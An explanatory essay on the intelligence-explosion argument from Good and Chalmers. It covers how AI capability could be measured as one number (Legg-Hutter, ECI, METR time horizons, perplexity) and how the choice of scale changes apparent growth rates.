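# Intelligence explosion: how fast can an agent's performance grow?

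## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would have to grow?

An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in the capability of machines that occurs because capable machines help build more capable ones. The growth need not be infinite, and people may still do part of the work. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote of such an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) and gave the argument its standard form in 1965. Philosophers and economists later took it up. The idea now matters in practice too, because AI systems do some of the research that leads to their successors. In September 2026, a group that included the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist warned that a year's worth of advances might arrive in weeks, but called this outcome far from certain (Olson 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Axios).

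### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

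Part of Good's argument holds up. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs machines better than people do, then it can presumably design something better than itself, unless it is already at some ceiling. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is harder to defend, because he didn't estimate how much better each new machine would be or how long each would take to build. The closest he came was a remark that if a machine of ordinary human intellect were possible, one at double the cost would fairly probably be ultraintelligent, which concerns only the first step.

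The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), illustrates the gap with a series of shrinking gains. One generation of machines brings a gain of 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on without end. Every machine outperforms its designer, yet performance never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. This is consistent with all of Good's premises. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the same point in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input slows the self-improvement loop.

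### Chalmers's version

Chalmers tried to state the missing step as a premise. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will soon be AI++. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon" within decades. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will to build the next machine, or active prevention.

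The last of these premises uses Good's reasoning, which Chalmers recast as an induction. The first AI+ exceeds its maker's intelligence by some ratio. If every machine in the line can build a successor that is better by at least that ratio, the line eventually passes any given level of intelligence. With a ratio of 1.1, it takes 49 generations to pass 100 times human intelligence. That is under a year at one week per generation, and about 245 years at five years per generation. The induction does not specify how long a generation takes. For speed, Chalmers added a separate assumption that later machines would run on hardware much faster than human brains.

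The argument keeps the ratio from shrinking by assuming what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regarded this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack the argument. His positive evidence for it was thin. He wrote that small differences in design capacity among humans, such as the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to produce large differences in what they design.

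Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right, but they show that the thesis is unsupported, not that it is false. Chalmers also needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach the target.

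"Intelligence" may not name a single measurable thing, so Chalmers made the argument without it. Let G be any cognitive capacity that can be scored with a positive number, such as programming ability, and let G′ be the highest G that a system can give to something it builds. G is self-amplifying if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if from then on any percentage rise in G brings at least as large a percentage rise in G′. Suppose people have a G of 1 and can build a system with a G of 1.1. That system can build one at 1.21 or above, which can build one at 1.331 or above, and the sequence continues without an upper limit.

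On this account, what has to grow is some capacity G that machines use to build machines. This growth matters only if it also raises a further capacity H that we care about, such as the ability to do science. Chalmers required only that a large enough G guarantee any chosen level of H. He allowed, for instance, that a hundredfold rise in H might take a thousandfold rise in G. This condition doesn't determine how fast H grows, so H could grow slowly even while G grows quickly. Cunningham and colleagues raise a present-day form of the problem, in which AI systems improve on AI research benchmarks but not at most economically valuable work.

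### Three meanings of "singularity"

Chalmers used "singularity" as another name for Good's explosion, but the word has at least three other uses. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used it to mean a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In this sense, people cannot foresee what comes next once minds greater than human ones drive events. Growth does not have to become infinite for this to happen, and Vinge described it as an exponential runaway.

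Readers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil associate the word "singularity" with accelerating technical change in general, which Kurzweil projects forward from past trends. This fits poorly with Vinge's meaning, because extending a smooth curve past the arrival of superhuman machines requires predictions about the period in which Vinge thought prediction fails.

In mathematics, a curve that grows towards a singularity passes every finite level before some finite date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "singularity" only in this sense, and "singular growth" below refers only to this kind of growth. Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" itself as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. The broader sense is more useful here, because growth could be enormous and still finite.

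### Recursive self-improvement

The feedback loop is called "recursive self-improvement", and writers disagree about what that means as well. According to Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in 2008 for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Few people now mean anything so specific. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two contributors to the paper Cunningham co-authored report that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI models to better models, some only to feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, and some only to full autonomy.

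*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects what people have meant by the term. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic, meant a system that could design and develop its own successor with no human help. Elsewhere, Clark distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

Cunningham and colleagues gave up on "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Ord uses it very inclusively, whether humans do almost all the work, none of it, or something in between, and whether the gains fizzle or explode. From here on, we follow Ord and use the term for any feedback loop in which AI systems contribute to building better AI systems, with or without human help. Recursive self-improvement in this sense is already happening, but we can't infer from that how fast AI systems will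 improve.

### The vocabulary of growth

Let A be a capability measure, meaning any single number that represents how capable AI systems are at a given time. If A is 100 now and 110 a year from now, its average rate of change is 10 points a year. The rate of change at an instant is written dA/dt. The percentage growth rate is the rate of change divided by the level of A, here 10 per cent a year. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4 in successive years has a rising rate of change but a constant percentage growth rate. Below, "accelerate" means that the percentage growth rate rises.

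Doubling time is the time A takes to double, which is about 7.3 years at 10 per cent growth a year. In Thorstad's two examples, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent growth a year, but twenty years if A doubles every two years.

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you have to double 1 to reach that number. The logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If A doubles every year, its logarithm rises by one every year, so a graph of the logarithm over time is a straight line.

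Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If a laboratory with 1 per cent more researchers makes 0.5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to claiming that the elasticity of design capacity with respect to intelligence is at least 1. In his fading series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, the elasticity is roughly 0.5.

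Four patterns of growth come up repeatedly. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, because its percentage rate keeps rising without bound. Singular growth is the extreme case, which passes every finite level before a fixed date. Here is one example of each, all starting from 2:

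| Year (t) | Linear: add 2 | Exponential: double | Super-exponential: square | Singular: 8/(4 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 | no finite value |

The values in the squared column become extremely large but are finite in every year. So growth can be super-exponential without being singular, a possibility that Ord thinks recent models of AI progress have neglected. Economists distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Cunningham traces these terms to Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

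The value in the singular column doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers quotes a 1996 story by Yudkowsky with the same intervals. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' working time, but the researchers are programs running on those computers, so each doubling halves the calendar time to the next. Yet up to year 3 the singular column is never above the linear one. The record so far, whether modest or spectacular, would not settle whether a singularity is coming.

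### Three separate questions

We can ask whether growth accelerates, whether it would become infinite in finite time, and whether it is fast enough to matter. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Acceleration is the most modest of the three claims. If A's growth rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent a year and stays there, growth has accelerated but is still only exponential. Growth may also accelerate only because companies buy more computers or hire more people, so Cunningham and colleagues look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with all such outside inputs held fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that this is hard to read off a graph, because progress can be rapid when the feedback is too weak to amplify itself, and feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

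Some growth equations have a singularity, meaning that they reach infinity in finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real machine to do this. Such an equation must stop fitting the facts before the date of the singularity, though it may fit well over a very large range of capability until then.

Whether growth is fast enough to matter depends on what it is compared with, such as the time governments need to respond. Capability that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year even if its growth rate never rose, whereas a singularity a thousand years off would leave plenty of time to prepare. Some economists use terms like "singularity" to mean only that growth has passed a certain speed. William Nordhaus, in a 2021 paper that Cunningham quotes, defined "Singularity" as the time when economic growth crosses 20 per cent a year. At that rate an economy doubles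 in a little under four years, and it could grow that fast without being on course to reach infinite output in finite time.

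## Can performance on many tasks be written as one function?

The capability measure A in a growth equation is a single number that nobody observes directly. People observe scores on particular tasks, such as the share of a set of programming problems that an AI system solves. A performance function P collects these scores. P(a, τ) is the score of agent a on task τ, where an agent can be a person, an AI system or a team. With a thousand tasks, P describes each agent by a thousand numbers. To turn these into A, someone has to decide how much each task counts and how to combine the scores.

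Even a single score usually depends on how much time, money or computation the agent may use. Cunningham's survey of ability metrics (METR, 2026) therefore describes each agent by a curve of score against expenditure. If the curve flattens early, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. If it keeps rising, the ranking of agents can depend on the budget. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the example of two chess engines, one of which may play better with little computation while the other gains more from a larger budget. From here on, "score" means the score at some fixed budget.

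### Two agents and three tasks

Suppose two agents have these scores out of 100:

| Task | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90 | 50 |
| Translation | 60 | 70 |
| Theorem proving | 30 | 60 |

If programming gets 60 per cent of the weight and the other tasks 20 per cent each, X averages 72 and Y averages 56. If theorem proving gets the 60 per cent instead, X averages 48 and Y averages 60. With equal weights, both average 60. The right weights depend on what we want the agents for, not on anything about X and Y.

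The result also depends on how the scores are combined. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores' product, which is about 54.5 for X and 59.4 for Y. This breaks the tie in Y's favour because a geometric mean falls sharply when any one score is low.

Some agents can be compared without choosing weights. One agent dominates another if it scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one, and it then has the higher average under any positive weights. But dominance leaves many pairs unranked because, as Sunehag notes, systems with advantages on different tasks can remain incomparable.

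For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, METR suggests that the overall pass rate could be enough to describe performance if every task is equally valuable, or if the order of difficulty is the same for all agents. Under the second condition, an agent that passes ten tasks passes the ten easiest. An agent with a higher pass rate passes all of those and more, so it dominates the first. X and Y violate this condition, since theorem proving is hardest for X and programming is hardest for Y. Whether one number can describe real AI systems therefore depends partly on how similar their strengths are, which is an empirical question.

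Dominance also establishes only the direction of progress, not its speed. Suppose an earlier version of X scored 45 on programming and the same as X on the other two tasks. X is better than its predecessor under any positive weights, but the improvement is 60 per cent if programming has most of the weight, 33 per cent under equal weights, and 23 per cent if theorem proving has most of the weight. Any reported growth rate for AI capability therefore depends on a choice of weights, even if that choice is unstated.

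### Equal weights and majority votes

Counting every possible task equally fails as a way to combine performance into one function. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, show that every learning or search algorithm does equally well on cases it has not yet seen when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

For example, an agent might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and have to predict the third. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one of the eight possible sequences and by 1 in another, so any rule the agent uses is right for exactly four of the eight, which is no better than random guessing does on average. The same holds for longer sequences, so if A gave every possible sequence equal weight, A would stay the same however much AI improved. Also, if there are infinitely many tasks, equal weights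 can't add up to 1.

A useful measure therefore has to favour some tasks over others. General intelligence is still possible, because the tasks we face come from a world with regularities, and agents that exploit those regularities do better.

We could also try to avoid weights by treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Suppose the order from best to worst is XYZ on programming, YZX on translation, and ZXY on theorem proving. Then X beats Y on two of the three tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. These majorities form a cycle, so they don't give an overall ranking, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

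The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules can't fully avoid such trouble. With three or more candidates, no rule that turns every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking can meet three modest conditions together. The first is that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the overall ranking places that candidate higher. The second is that the order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. The third is that no single voter always decides the result. If tasks are the voters and AI systems are the candidates, then unless one task decides everything, such a rule must sometimes fail to rank a system above one it beats on every task, or let the order of two systems depend on how a third performed.

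Scores contain more information than rankings, but they avoid Arrow's problem only if we can compare them across tasks. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the problem remains when voters give numerical scores in units that nobody can compare. We therefore have to decide how many points of translation are worth one point of theorem proving. The geometric mean requires somewhat less comparison, because multiplying every agent's translation score by ten raises every geometric mean by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. But we still have to choose how much each task counts.

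### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general choice of weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum includes every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is a task with its rules and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

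This avoids the no-free-lunch problem, because environments with short programs have regularities that an agent can learn. It also covers a very wide range of tasks, including ones that change over time or involve other agents. The weights add to no more than 1, so the score has an upper limit. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no computer can run AIXI exactly.

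The main objection is that K, as a program length, depends on the programming language, or more formally on the reference machine that runs the program. Switching machines changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. But a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how badly the choice of reference machine can affect AIXI. They constructed machines that give the most weight to environments that punish any departure from some arbitrary policy. On such a machine, AIXI follows that policy, however poor, as long as it keeps earning some reward. They also proved that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. The ranking of policies therefore depends entirely on the weights, which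 come from a choice of machine that the theory doesn't settle.

Sunehag points out that the formula also leaves out the agent's own computation. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs a million times as much computation. This is a serious gap for a theory of how fast machines might improve their successors.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from a different idea. Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence if the system had unlimited practice, or if its designers built the solution in. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for a chosen range of tasks,

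intelligence = average of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant information built into the system at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. If two systems with negligible priors reach the same skill on the same hard task, but one needs a thousand times as much experience, its score is a thousandth of the other's.

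This captures something that ordinary test scores miss, but the quantities in the formula are very hard to obtain. Chollet defined them using the lengths of shortest programs, which no algorithm can compute in general. The measure also fits the question of an intelligence explosion poorly because, as Sunehag observes, it concerns the resources needed to acquire a capability rather than those needed to use it. A system that learned chip design very inefficiently could still design excellent chips, and its successors would benefit from them.

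### Thresholds above human level

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes capability beyond human level with thresholds instead of a scale. It takes inspiration from the Legg–Hutter measure, but its use of the measure "is not literal". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually every task of human interest.

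Genewein and colleagues illustrate the higher bar with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time. The fixed date matters because better tools make people more capable. Without it, people could in theory match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

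Requiring superiority on virtually every task is close to requiring dominance, so this definition mostly avoids the problem of weights. But a system that passes the bar on nine tasks out of ten isn't an ASI, and the definition doesn't measure how close it is. Genewein and colleagues expect that progress may be uneven across tasks. We could use their thresholds to date the arrival of ASI, but not as the A in a growth equation.

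### One number from benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extracts a scale from existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while, since weak models all score near zero on it and strong models all score near 100 per cent. Many pairs of models have also never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, get round both problems by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. They assume that

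score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

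The data don't determine the capability scale's zero point or unit. If we add 5 to every capability and every difficulty, the predicted scores stay the same. Ho and colleagues therefore assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent. The public version of the index uses different units, in which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at about 154. We can compare gaps between models on either scale, but a 10 per cent rise in capability has no fixed meaning, because the percentage depends on where zero is.

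The formula also implies that a model with a higher C does better on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham analyzed much the same data and found that two numbers explain most of the variation in scores. The first is roughly general capability. He named the second "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

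Still, the single number works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for about 81 per cent of the variation on average. This is evidence that tasks had broadly the same order of difficulty for all the models tested, which is the condition under which one number is enough. That may be because companies trained these models in similar ways on similar data. A system trained very differently might not fit on the same line.

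The ECI's weights depend on which benchmarks people have built and how many models have taken each one; nobody chooses them explicitly. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Human time as a unit

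METR's time horizon has a unit that is easier to interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that an AI system completes with 50 per cent success. They collected human working times for a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent:

chance of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

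In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

This is the ECI formula with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, whereas the ECI infers it from AI models' results. The two measures agree quite closely in practice. Ho and colleagues found that a rise of one unit on their scale goes with a roughly fortyfold increase in time horizon.

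The time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a machine, and the results depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks determine one important part of the scale. Most of them involve cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. A company could therefore raise a model's measured horizon without improving the model as much on other tasks.

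Transformer's *Against the METR graph* warns that models may have seen the answers to some tasks in training, a problem called contamination. It estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks METR took from one of its main collections carry some risk of contamination, and that about a third have solutions in models' training data. It is even more critical of how METR obtained the human working times. These problems affect the level of the horizon, and also its growth if some models benefit more than others.

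The measure also has a practical upper limit. Once an agent succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent can no longer be estimated from the data. METR quotes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which removing a limit on computation made success rates so high that time horizons could not be calculated. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to measure how long people take to do them, which is expensive for tasks that take several months and impossible for tasks that no person can do.

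METR's survey discusses a related measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human with the same budget. If the agent does better at every budget, there is no largest one, so the horizon is undefined. The survey suggests that the ratio of human cost to AI cost for the same result is still useful then, as long as people can achieve the result.

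### Falling costs and falling errors

Costs can also provide a measure without any comparison to people. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* takes a fixed set of research tasks and asks how much cheaper they have become. For a finite list of tasks, its measure is

x(t) = Σ φ(q) · ln[c₀(q) / c_t(q)]

where φ(q) is the weight of task q, c₀(q) is the lowest cost of completing it to a given standard at the starting date, and c_t(q) is the lowest cost at time t. Suppose there are two tasks with equal weights. One falls in cost from $100 to $10 and the other from $100 to $50. Then x is about 1.5, which corresponds to a typical fall in cost by a factor of about 4.5. The prices of resources such as computing stay fixed in the calculation, so cheaper chips alone don't count as progress.

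AI agents often fail, so the cost of a task has to include failed attempts. One method, described in METR's survey, is to divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs $8 on average, provided someone can tell which answer is correct.

This measure suits the study of recursive self-improvement because we can choose the tasks and weights to match the work of building AI. It has no built-in ceiling as long as costs can keep falling. Its weakness is that it leaves out new abilities. If no system could do a task at the starting date, the initial cost was infinite and the formula breaks down, so the task must be excluded. METR's survey gives some reason to think this is a large omission, since new models seem to achieve results that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price. Burtsev describes the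 measure as a local coordinate for research capability and "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence".

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to pin down an aggregate by listing the properties it should have. If performance improves on some tasks and worsens on none, the measure must not fall. Changing its zero or its unit must not affect any qualitative conclusion. And adding redundant tasks must not change it, apart from its zero and unit. Many formulas meet these conditions, so they go on to choose a specific one:

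I(t) = constant − Σ w_τ · ln[L_τ(t) / L*_τ]

L_τ(t) is the error, or loss, on task τ at time t, L*_τ is the lowest error any system could achieve on it, and w_τ is the task's weight. Using logarithms helps when reliability matters. If the minimum error is tiny, cutting errors from 10 per cent to 1 per cent counts as much as cutting them from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, even though the success rate rises by 9 percentage points in the first case and only 0.9 in the second.

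However, the formula fits badly with the paper's purpose, which is to find out when capability would become infinite in finite time. If L*_τ really is the lowest possible error, then I has a maximum, and infinite capability is impossible by definition. For example, with a single task whose error is now twice the minimum, I can never rise by more than ln 2, or about 0.69.

Jafari and colleagues' test for runaway growth depends on the weights of the tasks, although they state that it doesn't. Suppose that the logarithm of the error falls at a steady pace on one task, and faster and faster on another. If nearly all the weight is on the first task, I grows almost steadily over the period in question, but if it is on the second, growth speeds up. The axioms don't determine which weights to use.

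### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always one half, log-perplexity is about 0.69 and perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

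In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared metric for limits on AI development (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). He argued that surprising new capabilities mainly come from better compression of data, which is mathematically equivalent to better prediction. He expected further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Companies would agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

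Perplexity covers many tasks with one number, because predicting the next token of a proof takes some mathematics and predicting the next token of a program takes some programming. It is attractive partly because it seems to avoid the problem of combining tasks. But the choice of text still determines how much each task counts, so two models could rank differently on a collection of computer code than on a collection of novels. Within either collection, a token that completes a routine phrase counts as much as one that contains the key step of an argument.

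The unit is also a problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln p add up to 100 for each. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.50. The companies can easily fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, provided they test their models on the same text.

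A model can also become more capable without predicting text any better, a deeper problem that counting characters doesn't solve. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, can make it much better at long projects without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The model could therefore improve a great deal while staying within the limit. A limit based on perplexity alone would even give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

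Another drawback of perplexity as a candidate for A is that log-perplexity on any realistic body of text has a minimum above zero, because even an ideal reader couldn't predict everything people write. Near that minimum, log-perplexity would barely fall even if later systems were far better at research.

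## How does the choice of scale change the growth rate?

Once we have chosen weights and a way to combine scores, we can rank AI systems, but to measure a growth rate, we also need to know how much better one system is than another. If each of three successive systems is better than the one before, we could score them 1, 2, 3, or 1, 2, 4, or 1, 10, 1,000. All three sets of scores rank the systems correctly, but the first shows linear growth, the second exponential growth, and the third faster-than-exponential growth.

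### Orders, gaps and ratios

An ordinal scale only ranks things, while a cardinal scale also measures the distances between them. Cardinal scales differ in whether their zero means anything. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* gives the example of two days, one at 90°F and the other at 45°F. The ratio of their temperatures is 2 in Fahrenheit but about 4.5 in Celsius (32.2° and 7.2°). Fahrenheit and Celsius are interval scales, on which we can compare differences between temperatures but not their ratios. Length and money have a true zero, so they have ratio scales, and "twice as much" means the same in any unit.

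A percentage growth rate depends on ratios between scores, so it is meaningful only on a ratio scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is only an interval scale. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the size of the gap between two scores is meaningful.

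### Is progress in chess linear or exponential?

Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale matters. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive number called a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Fogelson and colleagues credit Ord with a simple picture in which each player holds as many lottery tickets as their strength and a single draw decides the game. A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times in four.

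The familiar Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a chess engine starts level with a human champion and gains 50 Elo points a year while the champion stays the same. If we ignore draws, the next 24 years look like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of beating the champion | Chance of beating the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
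| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The engine's Elo rating grows linearly, while its odds of winning grow exponentially, by about 33 per cent a year. Its probability of winning barely changes after year 16. Ord notes that papers sometimes contrast the "linear" progress of chess AI with faster progress elsewhere, although the same game results could equally be described as "exponential" progress.

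The scale also affects whether a leader is pulling away. Suppose a second engine always rates 200 points above the first. Its lead is constant in Elo, but the gap in strength grows tenfold every eight years, and the gap in the chance of beating the champion shrinks over 16 years from 26 percentage points to less than one. By then, the second engine has almost no advantage for someone who only wants to beat human champions. Fogelson and colleagues observe that any cheap smartphone can now beat them.

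Relabeling the levels of any continuously rising measure of performance can make its growth linear, exponential or faster still. Suppose we label each level with the number of years after 2020 at which AI systems first reached it. Performance then rises by exactly one unit a year. If we instead use 2 raised to that number, performance doubles every year, and if we use 1 divided by (10 minus that number), it approaches infinity as 2030 nears. The systems and their histories are the same in all three cases.

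### What survives relabelling

Relabelling the scale doesn't change the order of the systems or the dates at which they reach each level. The time between two levels is therefore the same on every scale, so we can talk about speed without choosing one. Ord imagines that people alone would have followed the path A(t), and that AI help turns it into A(10t). Each year then brings as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade, whatever units A has.

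A sudden change of pace also remains visible when we change the scale. If systems start passing through levels twice as fast on a certain date, the curve becomes twice as steep on that date on any smooth scale. Gradual acceleration depends on the scale, because we can remove it by compressing the top or create it by stretching the top. Whether growth accelerates may therefore have no answer until someone chooses a scale, even if outside inputs are held fixed.

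Whether growth is singular depends much less on the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A and its logarithm are similar. For example, the natural logarithm of A passes 1,000 when A passes e^1,000. If A passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, so both measures have a singularity on the same date.

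Super-exponential growth can disappear when the scale changes. If A = e^(e^t), then A grows super-exponentially, its logarithm e^t grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that, t, grows linearly, though all three stay finite at every finite t.

We can also see this in the equation dA/dt = kA^r. If we measure progress by B = A^c, where c is any positive number, the new exponent is 1 + (r − 1)/c, which stays on the same side of 1 as r. With r = 3, squaring A gives an exponent of 2, and raising A to the power of 20 gives 1.1. Taking the logarithm of A changes the equation more. With r = 2, B = ln A follows dB/dt = ke^B, which is no longer a power law, though B still becomes infinite on the same date as A.

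Many pairs of measures aren't similar. For instance, the odds of winning can rise forever, while the chance of winning stops at 100 per cent. Two measures may also not be similar because they describe different things. Ord doubts that unlimited computational efficiency would make an AI system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so performance might level off on other tasks. Efficiency could then have a singularity while a broader measure of capability did not.

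### An agent that becomes perfectly reliable

Suppose an agent fails 0.10 times an hour on some type of task, and this rate falls by 0.02 every year. The mean time between failures is 1 divided by the rate.

| Year | Failures per hour | Mean hours between failures | Chance of an hour without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 90.5% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 12.5 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 16.7 | 94.2% |
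| 3 | 0.04 | 25 | 96.1% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 50 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

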